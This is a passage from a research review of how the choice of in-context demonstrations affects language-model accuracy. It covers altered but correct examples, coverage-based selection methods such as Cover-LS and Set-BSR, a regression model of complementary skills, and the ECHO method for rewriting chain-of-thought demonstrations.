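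The single-operation examples showed exactly the steps the query required, yet adding more of them usually lowered accuracy. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one operation, especially when the prompt had more examples of it. The shared symbols seem to have caused much of this problem. When the researchers gave the combined examples and the query different symbols from the single-operation examples, adding more single-operation examples had little effect.

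Writing out the intermediate result in the combined examples raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 77.2% to 92.2% in one setting, but it did not remove the problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues then labelled every example with its position in the sequence and put question marks where a step was missing. This raised accuracy from 58.2% to 75.1% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 80.8% to 87.2% for Llama-2-70B, though it fell slightly for Llama-2-7B. The original examples already contained useful steps, but most of the models performed better when the examples also showed where those steps belonged.

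### Correct demonstrations with altered inputs

Qiu and colleagues tested whether correct demonstrations can mislead a model on more familiar tasks. They altered the questions in some demonstrations, kept every answer correct, and left the queries unchanged.

| Dataset | Task | Demonstrations | Alteration | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Judge whether a film review is positive | 32 | Reverse the sentiment | Changed to match |
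| ProverQA | Decide whether a statement follows from given facts | 8 | Add irrelevant facts and shuffle the order | Unchanged |
| PROBLEMATHIC | Solve arithmetic word problems | 16 | Add irrelevant quantities | Unchanged |

In an SST-2 example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" was changed to "I can't say …", which changed its label from positive to negative. In an arithmetic example about 4 marbles and 7 more, the marbles' weights in kilograms were added, but the question still asked for the number of marbles.

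The researchers altered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the demonstrations. They tested models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from five families: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5. They tested only the Llama-2 models on arithmetic. As a control on SST-2, they replaced review sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", so that the altered demonstrations showed the format and the labels but nothing about sentiment. They averaged the SST-2 results over 100 random choices of which demonstrations to replace.

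| Model | No demonstrations | None altered | 50% altered | 75% altered | All altered | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 80.3% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.0% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 95.7% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 95.9% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
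| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

As demonstrations were altered, Llama-2-7B's score fell 43 points, ending nearly 40 points below its score with no demonstrations. Most of the drop came after more than half the demonstrations had changed. Larger models usually lost less, and Llama-3.1-70B stayed at or near 100% throughout. But two 2026 models, Gemma-4 2B and Qwen3.5-9B, still did worse with altered demonstrations than with none.

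For most of the models that lost accuracy, the neutral facts did less harm than the altered reviews, so irrelevance alone cannot explain the losses. There were exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 92.0% with neutral facts and 96.5% with altered reviews when a quarter of its demonstrations were replaced.

The altered reviews were close to the originals in wording, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, so an embedding search would be unlikely to exclude them. When Qiu and colleagues made the altered wording less similar to the original, the damage was milder at low replacement rates. A demonstration may do the most harm when it looks like the query but belongs to a different kind of problem.

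On ProverQA, the losses depended on difficulty. In the easy set, no model lost more than 0.8 points when all eight demonstrations were altered. The hard set produced larger losses:

| Model | No demonstrations | None altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
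| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

Altered demonstrations usually helped less than unaltered ones, but most models still did better with them than with no demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4 31B did worse with altered demonstrations than with none, though even unaltered demonstrations lowered Gemma-4 31B's accuracy.

The arithmetic results are less regular. On complex problems, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B versions did not get worse. On simple problems, the 7B model fell from 79.0% to 69.6% and the 70B model from 73.5% to 67.1%, but the 13B model rose slightly. The detailed results include no scores without demonstrations, so they show that the altered demonstrations lost value, but not whether they were worse than none.

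### How a correct example gets negative utility

Qiu and colleagues explain the losses through the share of the model's evidence that comes from altered demonstrations. Call this share m. If demonstration i has weight w in the model's prediction and is one of the altered ones, removing it changes the share to

(m − w) / (1 − w)

This is lower than m whenever some of the evidence comes from unaltered demonstrations. If a higher share means more errors, removing the altered demonstration reduces errors, so that demonstration has negative utility.

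The Llama-2-7B results allow a rough estimate of a demonstration's utility. The model's error rate on SST-2 rose from 5.0% to 19.7% as the altered share went from 0.50 to 0.75, or about 0.6 points for each extra 0.01. Suppose 20 of 32 demonstrations are altered and all have equal weight, so the share is 0.625. Removing an altered one leaves 19 of 31, or 0.613, and lowers the error rate by about 0.7 points, so its utility is about −0.7 points. Removing an unaltered one raises the share to 0.645 and the error rate by about 1.2 points, for a utility of about +1.2. The experiment replaced demonstrations rather than removing them one at a time, so nobody has measured these values directly.

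Scoring demonstrations one at a time can miss harm that they do as a set. If all 32 demonstrations are altered, removing one still leaves the altered share at 1, so the formula assigns each a utility of zero, even though together they cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 96.4% to 56.9%.

The usefulness of demonstrations also depends on the queries, so the same examples can be harmful for one kind of query and very useful for another. When the researchers altered the test reviews as well, 11 of the 15 models did better with altered demonstrations than with unaltered ones. Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.3% with unaltered demonstrations, 79.1% with none and 99.2% with altered ones. But matching the demonstrations to the queries did not always help. Qwen3.5-2B scored 39.2% with unaltered demonstrations, 58.2% with none and 15.8% with altered ones.

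The weights may also vary with position, but not in the same way for every model. When 24 of 32 demonstrations were altered, Llama-2-7B scored 77.5% with the altered ones last and 81.1% with them first, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.1% with them last and 83.4% with them first. The Llama-2-7B difference is weak evidence, because the model's score with random positions differed by more than that between this test (88.2%) and the main one (80.3%).

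### Demonstrations from another subject

A demonstration can also come from a different subject and still help. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) took demonstrations from one reasoning dataset and queries from another. Gemma3-27B solved 77.7% of logic puzzles without demonstrations and 90.0% with demonstrations from ProofWriter, a dataset of deductive proofs. Smaller models were less reliable. Gemma3-4B fell from 93.0% to 65.4% on a deduction test when its demonstrations were logic puzzles chosen by shared words, but only to 90.6% when they were chosen by embedding search.

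Liu, Li and colleagues attribute the gains to reasoning patterns that the datasets share. That explanation fits the proofs, but school arithmetic problems also raised Gemma3-27B's score on the logic puzzles, by 7.0 to 11.7 points. Some of the gain may come from seeing a worked answer in the expected format. Comparing the retrieved demonstrations with random ones from the same source would help separate the two explanations.

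### Training with random or similar demonstrations

A model's training may also affect how well it performs when demonstrations are unlike the query. *Contrast Matters* fine-tunes four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts containing up to five demonstrations. Because fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the results are only indirect evidence about prompting.

The researchers compared choosing the training demonstrations at random, by similarity to the training question, and as a mixture. In the mixture, half the prompts had random demonstrations, a quarter had the most similar ones, and a quarter had one demonstration chosen with a preference for similarity and the rest chosen at random. Some prompts also included a paraphrase of the question with its correct answer. The main test was translation from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. They grouped the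 test prompts by the similarity between the query and its closest demonstration, from low (below 0.33) to high (above 0.67).

Models trained with random demonstrations had almost the same accuracy however similar the demonstrations were to the query. When a very similar demonstration was available, they did worse than models fine-tuned without any demonstrations. Models trained with similar demonstrations improved as similarity rose, but were the weakest of the fine-tuned models when similarity was low. Models trained with a mixture of random and similar demonstrations did well across the range.

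Three probes followed what the models learned during training:

- The in-weights score compares a model's output with random demonstrations to its output with none. A high score means that the demonstrations hardly affect the output.
- The in-context score uses a prompt with a paraphrase of the query, its correct answer and several random examples. It averages the output's similarity to each demonstration's answer, giving more weight to demonstrations whose questions are closer to the query.
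- The copy score uses the same prompt with the answers shuffled, so that none belongs to its question. A model that matches questions would give the answer now attached to the paraphrase. The score is the output's highest similarity to any of the other answers.

The in-context score fell steadily when the training demonstrations were random, because they rarely helped with the question and so training did little to teach the model to use them. With demonstrations similar to the query, the in-weights score stayed lower and the copy score was higher than with random ones. The model could often rely on a close example, so it learned less of the task itself.

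A model that ignored the prompt and translated correctly would also get a high copy score, because after the shuffle the query's correct answer belongs to an unrelated demonstration. Individual outputs are therefore clearer evidence of copying. When one model trained on similar examples was asked to translate "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into Tamil, it copied, word for word, the translation of a sentence about a fire at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison. The two sentences had little in common besides the word "Iraq".

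The pattern did not hold when the task was to write database queries, where training on similar demonstrations did not hurt accuracy at low similarity. The pool was small, so even the nearest examples were often not very close, and the training prompts already contained a mixture. It is also unclear whether similar and random examples must appear in the same prompt. In a further translation test, alternating between all-random and all-similar prompts did as well as the full mixture once the researchers removed the paraphrases.

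## How demonstrations complement one another

Some queries need several skills that no single demonstration in the pool shows. The coverage of a set of demonstrations is the share of those skills that appear somewhere in the set:

coverage = (needed skills that at least one demonstration shows) / (all skills the query needs)

Answering the question about the baker's bags of rolls takes three skills: finding a quarter of a number, subtracting, and dividing into equal groups. Three demonstrations can cover all of these even if each shows only one. One might involve finding a quarter of a batch, another counting the eggs left after a cook has used some, and a third packing oranges into bags.

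Demonstrations can be diverse without covering the skills a query needs. Questions about a triangle, a date and a pair of dice are very diverse, but they cover none of the three skills needed for the baker question. Near-copies of that question would cover all three with almost no diversity. Diversity can therefore raise coverage only when the closest demonstrations lack a needed skill and more distant ones supply it.

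### Mixing incomplete demonstrations

Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, tested whether a model can combine skills from separate demonstrations. They used Meta's OPT-175B and OpenAI's davinci (the original GPT-3), text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, all now of historical interest.

One task was to join the last letters of two words, so that "Bill Gates" gives "ls". A complete chain of thought names the two letters and then joins them. The researchers made one version with the letters blanked out in the first step and another with the joining step blanked out, keeping the correct final answer in both. The mixed prompt had two demonstrations of each kind. A second task followed a coin through two steps, each of which might flip it, and used eight demonstrations with similar gaps.

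| Task | Model | First step hidden | Second step hidden | Mixture | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | OPT-175B | 11.0% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Letters | davinci | 16.0% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 59.0% |
| Letters | text-davinci-001 | 21.5% | 68.0% | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| Coin | OPT-175B | 71.0% | 84.0% | 93.5% | 94.0% |
| Coin | davinci | 88.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 89.5% |
| Coin | text-davinci-001 | 61.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |

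On the letter task, every demonstration in the mixed prompt had a step hidden, but text-davinci-001 still came within 3 points of the score it got with complete demonstrations. The strongest model, text-davinci-002, scored 100% on both tasks whichever step was hidden, so mixing demonstrations could not raise its score.

The third task was closer to ordinary use. The researchers sorted school word problems from GSM8K by the operations in their solutions. The 1,150 test problems all needed both addition and multiplication, such as finding the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The prompt contained eight demonstrations that needed only addition, eight that needed only multiplication, or four of each.

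| Model | Addition only | Multiplication only | Four of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 6.8% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| davinci | 13.5% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| text-davinci-001 | 14.1% | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | 50.3% | 50.1% | 52.0% |

The mixture did best with every model. With davinci, replacing half of the multiplication examples with addition examples raised accuracy, even though addition examples were clearly worse on their own. The value of a demonstration thus depends on what else is in the prompt.

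The gains are small, though. For text-davinci-002, the lead over addition demonstrations alone is about 20 problems, and the figures average only four random draws of demonstrations. The model could presumably add and multiply already, so it had little to learn from the prompt. In the letter task, the weaker models seem to have depended on the prompt for the steps.

It is hard to identify automatically which reasoning steps two examples share, so Ye and colleagues used diversity as a stand-in. Their selection rule, maximal marginal relevance, usually did slightly better than nearest neighbours.

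### Covering the parts of a program

Coverage is easier to measure in semantic parsing, the task of translating a request into a formal program, because the program consists of identifiable parts. *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (Levy, Bogin and Berant, 2022) gives the example "Book a meeting with Jake's supervisor". A pool may contain a request to book a meeting with Jake and a question about who Jake's supervisor is, but nothing that combines the two. The nearest neighbours may then all be requests for meetings.

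Their method, Cover-LS, looks for examples that contain the parts of the program the query needs. A program can be drawn as a tree in which each function branches into its arguments. A local structure is a connected piece of that tree, from a single symbol upwards. The method works as follows:

1. A smaller model, fine-tuned on the pool, guesses one or more programs for the query.
2. The method lists the local structures in these guesses, from largest to smallest.
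3. For the first structure on the list, it finds the examples that contain it and adds the one most similar to the query.
4. It crosses off every structure that this example contains, and removes from the pool any example whose program differs only in names and numbers.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with the next uncovered structure. If the list runs out before the prompt is full, it starts again from the full list.

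The guess can be wrong as a whole and still be useful, provided that it contains the right pieces.

Levy and colleagues tested the method with Codex and 24 demonstrations. In one dataset, each query combined creating a calendar event with looking someone up in an organisation. They varied how many examples in the pool combined the two.

| Combined examples in the pool | Nearest neighbours | Varied structures | Query's words covered | Cover-LS | Cover-LS, correct program known |
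|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% | 34.7% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| 8 | 34.0% | 44.0% | 51.0% | 53.3% | 77.3% |
| 16 | 35.7% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 58.3% | 73.5% |
| 32 | 50.3% | 59.7% | 69.7% | 73.5% | 75.3% |

The "varied structures" method prefers examples that are relevant to the query and differ from one another, without considering which structures the query needs. The next column shows a simpler form of Cover-LS that covers the words of the query and needs no guess. The last column shows what coverage could achieve with perfect information, using the correct program to choose the demonstrations.

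Cover-LS was the best practical method whenever the pool had some combined examples. When it had none, the smaller model could not predict these programs at all, and Cover-LS searched for the wrong pieces, so covering the words in the query worked much better. Cover-LS had only a small benefit when the test queries resembled the pool. On ordinary questions about US geography, it scored 88.7%, against 86.3% for nearest neighbours.

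Comparing the contents of the prompts helps separate the effect of coverage from that of diversity. With eight combined examples in the pool, the nearest neighbours contained 70.0% of the structures the query needed, the varied set 76.1% and the Cover-LS set 86.8%. The varied set had more distinct structures than the Cover-LS set, about 4,200 against 3,600, but its accuracy was 9 points lower. Variety was most useful when it consisted of structures the query needed. The Cover-LS demonstrations were also nearly as relevant as the nearest neighbours, with an average cosine similarity to the query of 0.47 against 0.50.

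Coverage also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Four chosen by Cover-LS gave roughly the same accuracy as 24 nearest neighbours.

### Scoring the whole set

Cover-LS depends on a model trained to guess programs, which most tasks do not have. Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, estimate coverage from the text of the query alone. They score a set of demonstrations Z for a query x as

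setcov(x, Z) = Σₛ max_{z in Z} c(s, z)

Here s runs over the aspects of the query, and c(s, z) measures how well demonstration z shows aspect s. Only the best demonstration counts for each aspect, so a second one that shows the same aspects equally well adds nothing.

In the version that worked best, Set-BSR, the aspects are the query's tokens. An encoder gives each token a vector that reflects its context, and c(s, z) is the highest cosine similarity between the vector for query token s and the vector for any token in demonstration z. The same measure applied to one demonstration at a time is called BSR.

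One of their examples is the request "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow". The table below uses invented scores to show the calculation for three candidates.

| Candidate | Jim | His manager | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A meeting with Jim tomorrow | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| An appointment with Jim for tomorrow | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| A meeting with Doug and his boss next week | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

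Ranking the candidates separately selects the first two, and that set still scores 2.2. Replacing the second with the third gives 1.0 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.9. When the prompt contained two requests about Jim, the language model failed to look up his manager, but it succeeded when the prompt included the request about Doug's boss.

Trying every possible set would take too long, so the method adds examples one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most. When no example raises it further, the method keeps the examples it has chosen and starts a new round of coverage. The score is submodular, meaning that an example never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller set within it. This property guarantees that the procedure reaches at least a fixed fraction of the best possible score.

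Codex's accuracy on semantic parsing with eight demonstrations averaged 53.4% when they were selected by cosine similarity, 61.2% with BSR and 70.3% with Set-BSR. A little under half of the improvement came from a better measure of relevance and the rest from choosing the examples as a set. On the calendar task with 32 combined examples in the pool, the three accuracies were 11.9%, 31.5% and 61.2%.

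Set-BSR did not outperform BSR on every task. On GSM8K, Codex scored 68.1% with BSR and 67.4% with Set-BSR. On film reviews, GPT-Neo-2.7B, a much smaller model, scored 90.9% with BSR but only 61.5% with Set-BSR, compared with 86.9% with random demonstrations.

Gupta and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the method. Once some aspects of the query are covered, the method selects only for the remaining ones, so it may choose an example that is a poor match overall. It also accounts only for what the query states in words. The baker's question doesn't contain the word "subtract", so a set of examples can match all its words and still leave out the subtraction step.

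### A regression model

Xiao and colleagues propose a mathematical model of why complementary demonstrations might help. Each example is a vector e, with a 1 for each skill it uses and a 0 for each skill it doesn't. Each skill has a hidden weight, and the answer is the sum of the weights of the skills used, or y = θ · e, where θ is the vector of weights. The language model receives the vector and answer for each demonstration and must predict the answer to a query e_q.

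When there are fewer demonstrations than skills, many different weights fit the demonstrations. Xiao and colleagues assume that the language model uses the minimum-norm solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. They base this on work by Akyürek and colleagues, who found such behaviour in transformers, the type of network behind language models, after training them on regression problems. If the rows of the matrix E are the demonstrations, and E† is its pseudoinverse (a generalised inverse), the loss is

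loss = ((θ − E†Eθ) · e_q)²

There is a simpler way to calculate it. Find the weighted combination of the demonstrations that comes closest to the query, and let r be the part of the query left over. The loss is then (θ · r)². If the weights are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so

expected loss = ‖r‖²/12 + (sum of the entries of r)²/4

Suppose there are four skills and the query needs the first two, so its vector is (1,1,0,0). Each demonstration below uses one needed skill and one irrelevant skill, so its cosine similarity with the query is 0.5.

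| Demonstrations | Closest combination | Remainder r | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1,0) and (1,0,0,1) | (2/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1, −1/3, −1/3) | 2/9 |
| (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,1,0) | (1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 0) | (2/3, 2/3, −2/3, 0) | 2/9 |
| (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2) | 1/12 |

For the first two pairs, ‖r‖² is 4/3 and the entries of r sum to 2/3, which gives 1/9 + 1/9. For the third pair, ‖r‖² is 1 and the entries sum to 0.

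Suppose, for example, that the weights are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so that the correct answer is 1.2. The first pair never shows the second skill, so the minimum-norm solution gives that skill a weight of 0 and predicts 0.8.

The second pair covers both needed skills, but both demonstrations also use the third skill, which is irrelevant to the query. The solution gives this shared skill too much weight (0.8 instead of 0.6) and the needed ones too little (0.6 and 0.2), so the prediction is again 0.8. The third pair also covers both needed skills, but its demonstrations have no skill in common, and its prediction of 1.0 is closer. Covering every needed skill is therefore not always enough, because sharing an irrelevant skill makes it harder to tell which skill produced the answer.

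### What the two theorems show

Xiao and colleagues prove two theorems about prompts with two demonstrations. Both compare nearest-neighbour selection with a rule that also favours examples unlike those already chosen.

In Theorem 4.2, the query needs l ≥ 200 skills, and the closest demonstrations each show half of them along with an equal number of irrelevant skills. The diverse rule picks two demonstrations that together cover all the needed skills and share no irrelevant ones. Nearest-neighbour selection does not account for overlap and has a higher expected loss.

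The difference can be large. With l = 200, the correct answer averages 100. The expected loss of the complementary pair is 200/24, or about 8, for a typical error of 3. Two nearest neighbours share, on average, 50 needed skills and 25 irrelevant ones. With that overlap, their expected loss is about 750, for a typical error of 27.

In Theorem 4.3, the closest demonstrations show all but one of the l needed skills and one irrelevant skill. The diverse rule gives relevance most of the weight, so it uses diversity only to choose among equally similar examples. It picks two that omit different needed skills and have different irrelevant ones, with an expected loss of 1/12 for any l. If the two share an irrelevant skill, the expected loss is

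(9l² − 7l + 2) / (12(2l − 1)²)

This is 2/9 when l = 2, as in the small example, and it approaches 3/16 as l grows, so it is always more than twice 1/12.

Xiao and colleagues present this as a benefit of diversity "beyond coverage", and the case with a shared irrelevant skill supports them. They also write that both methods always cover the whole query, but in one case in their proof, two demonstrations omit the same needed skill, so part of the advantage does come from coverage. The theorem still holds because the same formula gives the loss in that case.

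In both theorems, the best candidates are equally similar to the query, so choosing diverse ones does not reduce relevance. The researchers also ran simulations with 200 skills in total and random pools of candidates, where diversity may reduce relevance.

| Skills per query | Demonstrations | Pool | Coverage, nearest | Coverage, diverse | Loss, nearest | Loss, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
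| 8 | 4 | 1,000 | 61% | 75% | 9.55 | 5.47 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 8 | 2,000 | 81% | 94% | 1.19 | 1.75 |

The first two rows agree with the theorems. In the third, diversity raised both coverage and the loss, so better coverage does not guarantee a better prediction even within the model.

### What the regression model leaves out

The minimum-norm solution gives a weight of zero to any skill missing from the demonstrations, but a real language model has learned many skills before it sees the prompt and can often subtract without an example of subtraction. The penalty for a missing skill also depends on the assumption that all weights are positive. If the weights had the same spread but averaged zero, the expected losses in the small example would be 1/9, 1/9 and 1/12, so the gap between them would be much narrower.

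Adding up weights also ignores the order of steps. In the baker's question, each step uses the result of the previous one, and dividing the rolls into bags before subtracting those sold gives the wrong answer.

The model also leaves out demonstrations that suggest the wrong task, since all of its demonstrations follow the same weights. Xiao and colleagues found that diversity often helped real models on harder tasks, but acknowledge that the internal mechanism is unclear.

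### When more examples of single skills lower accuracy

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (October 2025) describes a setting in which demonstrations suggest the wrong task. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested 12 open models on nine combinations of two operations. In the symbol experiments, adding examples of single operations usually lowered accuracy on queries that combined two, while adding examples of the combination raised it.

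Conversely, adding more combined examples lowered accuracy on queries that needed a single operation. The models seem to have treated the examples as showing competing tasks instead of parts of one task.

Written intermediate steps did not always prevent this. For a query that asked for the opposites of "Grow" and "Respect" in reverse order, one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. The second step should only have swapped these words, but the model also replaced them with their opposites again and answered "Respect Grow" instead of "Disrespect Shrink".

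The researchers' theory compares two ways of learning a task with T steps, each of which follows one of H possible rules. If a learner treats the whole task as a single rule, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to T × ln H. If it knows which examples belong to which step and sees the intermediate results, the number grows only with ln H + ln T. For five steps, 1,000 possible rules and a 5% chance of failure, the first guarantee requires about 3.3 times as many examples as the second. These results show what some learning method could achieve, but they don't show what language models do.

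### How both findings can hold

Ye and colleagues, Levy and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations fixed and changed their content. Liu, Xu and colleagues instead kept the number of combined examples fixed and added more single-operation ones. Even their smallest prompts had two examples of each operation, so the additional examples showed no new skill, but they did reduce the combined examples' share of the prompt. With five combined examples, that share fell from 5 in 9 to 5 in 65 as the number of single-operation examples rose from 2 to 30 for each operation.

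The incomplete demonstrations also differed. In the letter task, every demonstration covered the whole task but left one step blank. In the symbol task, a single-operation example was a complete example of a shorter task, so a model that copied it would stop too early. Liu, Xu and colleagues helped most models by putting question marks in place of the missing steps, which made these examples much like Ye and colleagues' incomplete demonstrations.

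The calendar results fit both findings. When the pool had no combined examples, Codex answered 40.7% of the queries correctly with demonstrations chosen to cover the correct program, against 17.0% with nearest neighbours, so it could combine some parts that it had seen only separately. When the pool contained eight combined examples, accuracy with the coverage-based demonstrations rose to 77.3%. Separate demonstrations of each skill can help, but examples that combine the skills seem to help more.

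A direct test would hold prompt length and the number of combined examples fixed, and compare prompts that show only one of the operations with prompts that show both. The conclusion is also limited because Liu, Xu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2025, and the larger models they did test lost little accuracy on the easier tasks when the prompt had many combined examples.

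## How varied demonstrations reduce dependence on one line of reasoning

Demonstrations can vary in their questions or in the methods used to solve them. The baker's question about 48 rolls has at least two solutions. One finds a quarter of 48, subtracts those 12 rolls and divides the remaining 36 into bags of 6. The other divides all 48 rolls into 8 bags and keeps three quarters of the bags. Both give 6 bags. A prompt that showed this question twice, once with each solution, would vary only in method. A prompt with questions about a baker, a library and a bus would vary only in its questions if every solution subtracted and then divided.

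Selectors that embed only the questions can control how much the questions differ, but they leave the variety of solution methods to chance. Huang and colleagues made two sets of edited competition problems, one in which the original method still worked and one in which it no longer worked. An embedding search found the original problems almost equally well from both sets. The average of 1 divided by the original's rank in the results was 0.995 for edits that kept the method and 0.986 for edits that broke it.

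### When one method becomes a template

Suppose every demonstration takes a fraction of a quantity, subtracts it and divides what is left. In the query, a baker packs a quarter of her 48 rolls in bags of 6, and the model must find the number of bags. The correct answer is 12 / 6 = 2, which requires no subtraction. A model that follows the template will subtract the 12 rolls from 48 and answer 36 / 6 = 6.

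A model can copy even the wording of the solutions in its prompt. In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) noticed that if all the hand-written solutions begin "The first … the second …", the model's own solutions tend to do so too. They concluded that the demonstrations themselves need some variety.

Huang and colleagues found that using the original problem and its solution as a demonstration helped nearly every model when the same method still solved the edited problem. When the edit broke the method, the demonstration could mislead models, but it also corrected 24% to 40% of the large closed models' errors, since some of the mathematics still applied. New errors offset most of these corrections, and the net gain for most models was under 5%.

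A model can also learn a template in training. One original problem asks for all whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and the edited version asks only for the smallest. With no demonstration in the prompt, OpenAI's o1-mini found the two solutions, 10 and 13, and in 5 of 20 attempts it gave both instead of only 10. Varying the demonstrations may do little to correct a habit learned in training.

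### ECHO

It would seem to follow that a prompt should show several ways of reasoning. Jin and Lu (2024), in *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought*, did the reverse. In their view, the solutions that Auto-CoT produces are too inconsistent for a model to learn a pattern from them. Their method, ECHO, keeps the varied questions and rewrites the solutions until they look alike:

1. Create k demonstrations as in Auto-CoT, one from each of k clusters of questions.
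2. Set one of the k demonstrations aside, put the others in the prompt in random order, and have the model solve the missing question again.
3. Replace the old chain with the new one, whether or not its answer is right. Do the same for every other demonstration, using the chains already rewritten.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then keep the first m demonstrations, usually 8, for the final prompt.

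Jin and Lu tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo on the ten datasets that Zhang and colleagues had used for Auto-CoT. They repeated the test with half as many demonstrations in the final prompt.

| Demonstrations | Average accuracy | With half as many |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-CoT | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| Written by people | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| ECHO, one round, k = m | 80.9% | not tested |
| ECHO, four rounds, k about 20 | 82.0% | 81.2% |

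About two thirds of ECHO's lead over Auto-CoT comes from three datasets: AQuA, StrategyQA (a set of yes-or-no questions), and the letter-joining task. The 82.0% is also somewhat inflated, because Jin and Lu seem to have chosen four rounds after comparing results on the same datasets. With one round, their original setting, ECHO only equalled the hand-written demonstrations.

In one demonstration, rewriting first corrected the model's reasoning and later introduced a new error. Danny found 30 wrappers at the park and now has 57, and the question asks how many he had at first. The model initially added the numbers and got 87. After one round of rewriting, it subtracted and got the correct answer, 27, and it still did after five. After 32 rounds, it combined the steps into one equation, included Danny's 17 bottle caps, and got 44. Average accuracy also rose and then fell, peaking at four rounds,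 though it stayed above Auto-CoT's.

Jin and Lu also varied the questions, choosing eight arithmetic demonstrations from different clusters, at random, or all from the query's own cluster. They report that ECHO, unlike Auto-CoT, improved as the demonstrations became more uniform. But after one round, ECHO did best with random demonstrations, and a second round helped more when the demonstrations were diverse. Their explanation is that varied solutions take longer to converge, while solutions from a single cluster may become too specific after one round.

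ECHO worked less well when no single pattern suited all the questions. Jin and Lu mixed 500 arithmetic problems from GSM8K with 500 StrategyQA questions, and ended up with three arithmetic demonstrations and five yes-or-no ones. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.2% on GSM8K and from 59.7% to 58.0% on StrategyQA. They attribute the drop to trying to impose one pattern on two different tasks. But they did not run Auto-CoT on the mixture, so part of the drop may come from having fewer demonstrations of each task.

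The model must also be able to carry out the reasoning pattern that the demonstrations share. In the coin-flip task, the hand-written demonstrations count the flips, since an even total leaves the coin heads up. The demonstrations from Auto-CoT and ECHO track the coin's state step by step. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, was poor at tracking the state, and scored 73.8% with ECHO's demonstrations, compared with 97.0% with the hand-written ones.

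GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, had almost nothing to gain from demonstrations. It solved 92.4% of GSM8K with ECHO and 92.3% with no demonstrations, a difference of about one of the 1,319 questions. It scored 91.9% with Auto-CoT and 90.9% with hand-written demonstrations.

### Varied reasoning within one prompt

ECHO's results suggest that varied reasoning within one prompt does not always help. GPT-3.5 did better when the solutions became more alike, while the questions still came from different clusters.

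Some of the improvement may have come from corrected mistakes, as in Danny's case, but correctness cannot explain all of it. On AQuA, GPT-3.5 scored 59.1% with ECHO's four demonstrations, two of which had wrong answers, and 56.7% with four correct demonstrations written by people.

The methods also may not have converged much. The rewritten chains share openings such as "First, we need to add" and label each number in brackets, but a subtraction problem still ends in a subtraction. Jin and Lu measured the solutions' diversity from their cosine similarities. Under one encoder, it was 0.66 for ECHO's solutions after three rounds and 0.76 for the hand-written ones. They give no figure for ECHO's solutions before rewriting, so this comparison does not show how much the rewriting changed diversity. The results suggest that a consistent layout helps, but they are weaker evidence against showing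 different strategies.

In *Diversity of Thought Improves Reasoning Abilities of LLMs*, Naik, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) varied the strategies directly. They had a model list approaches to a type of problem, such as working backwards or eliminating options, and had GPT-4 solve the standard hand-written demonstrations again using each approach. One version put all the approaches in a single prompt and had the model answer the query once with each. The other used a separate prompt for each approach. Both versions took the most common answer.

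| GPT-4, with demonstrations | AQuA | Counting and probability |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary prompt | 71.9% | 66.5% |
| All approaches in one prompt | 79.9% | 72.0% |
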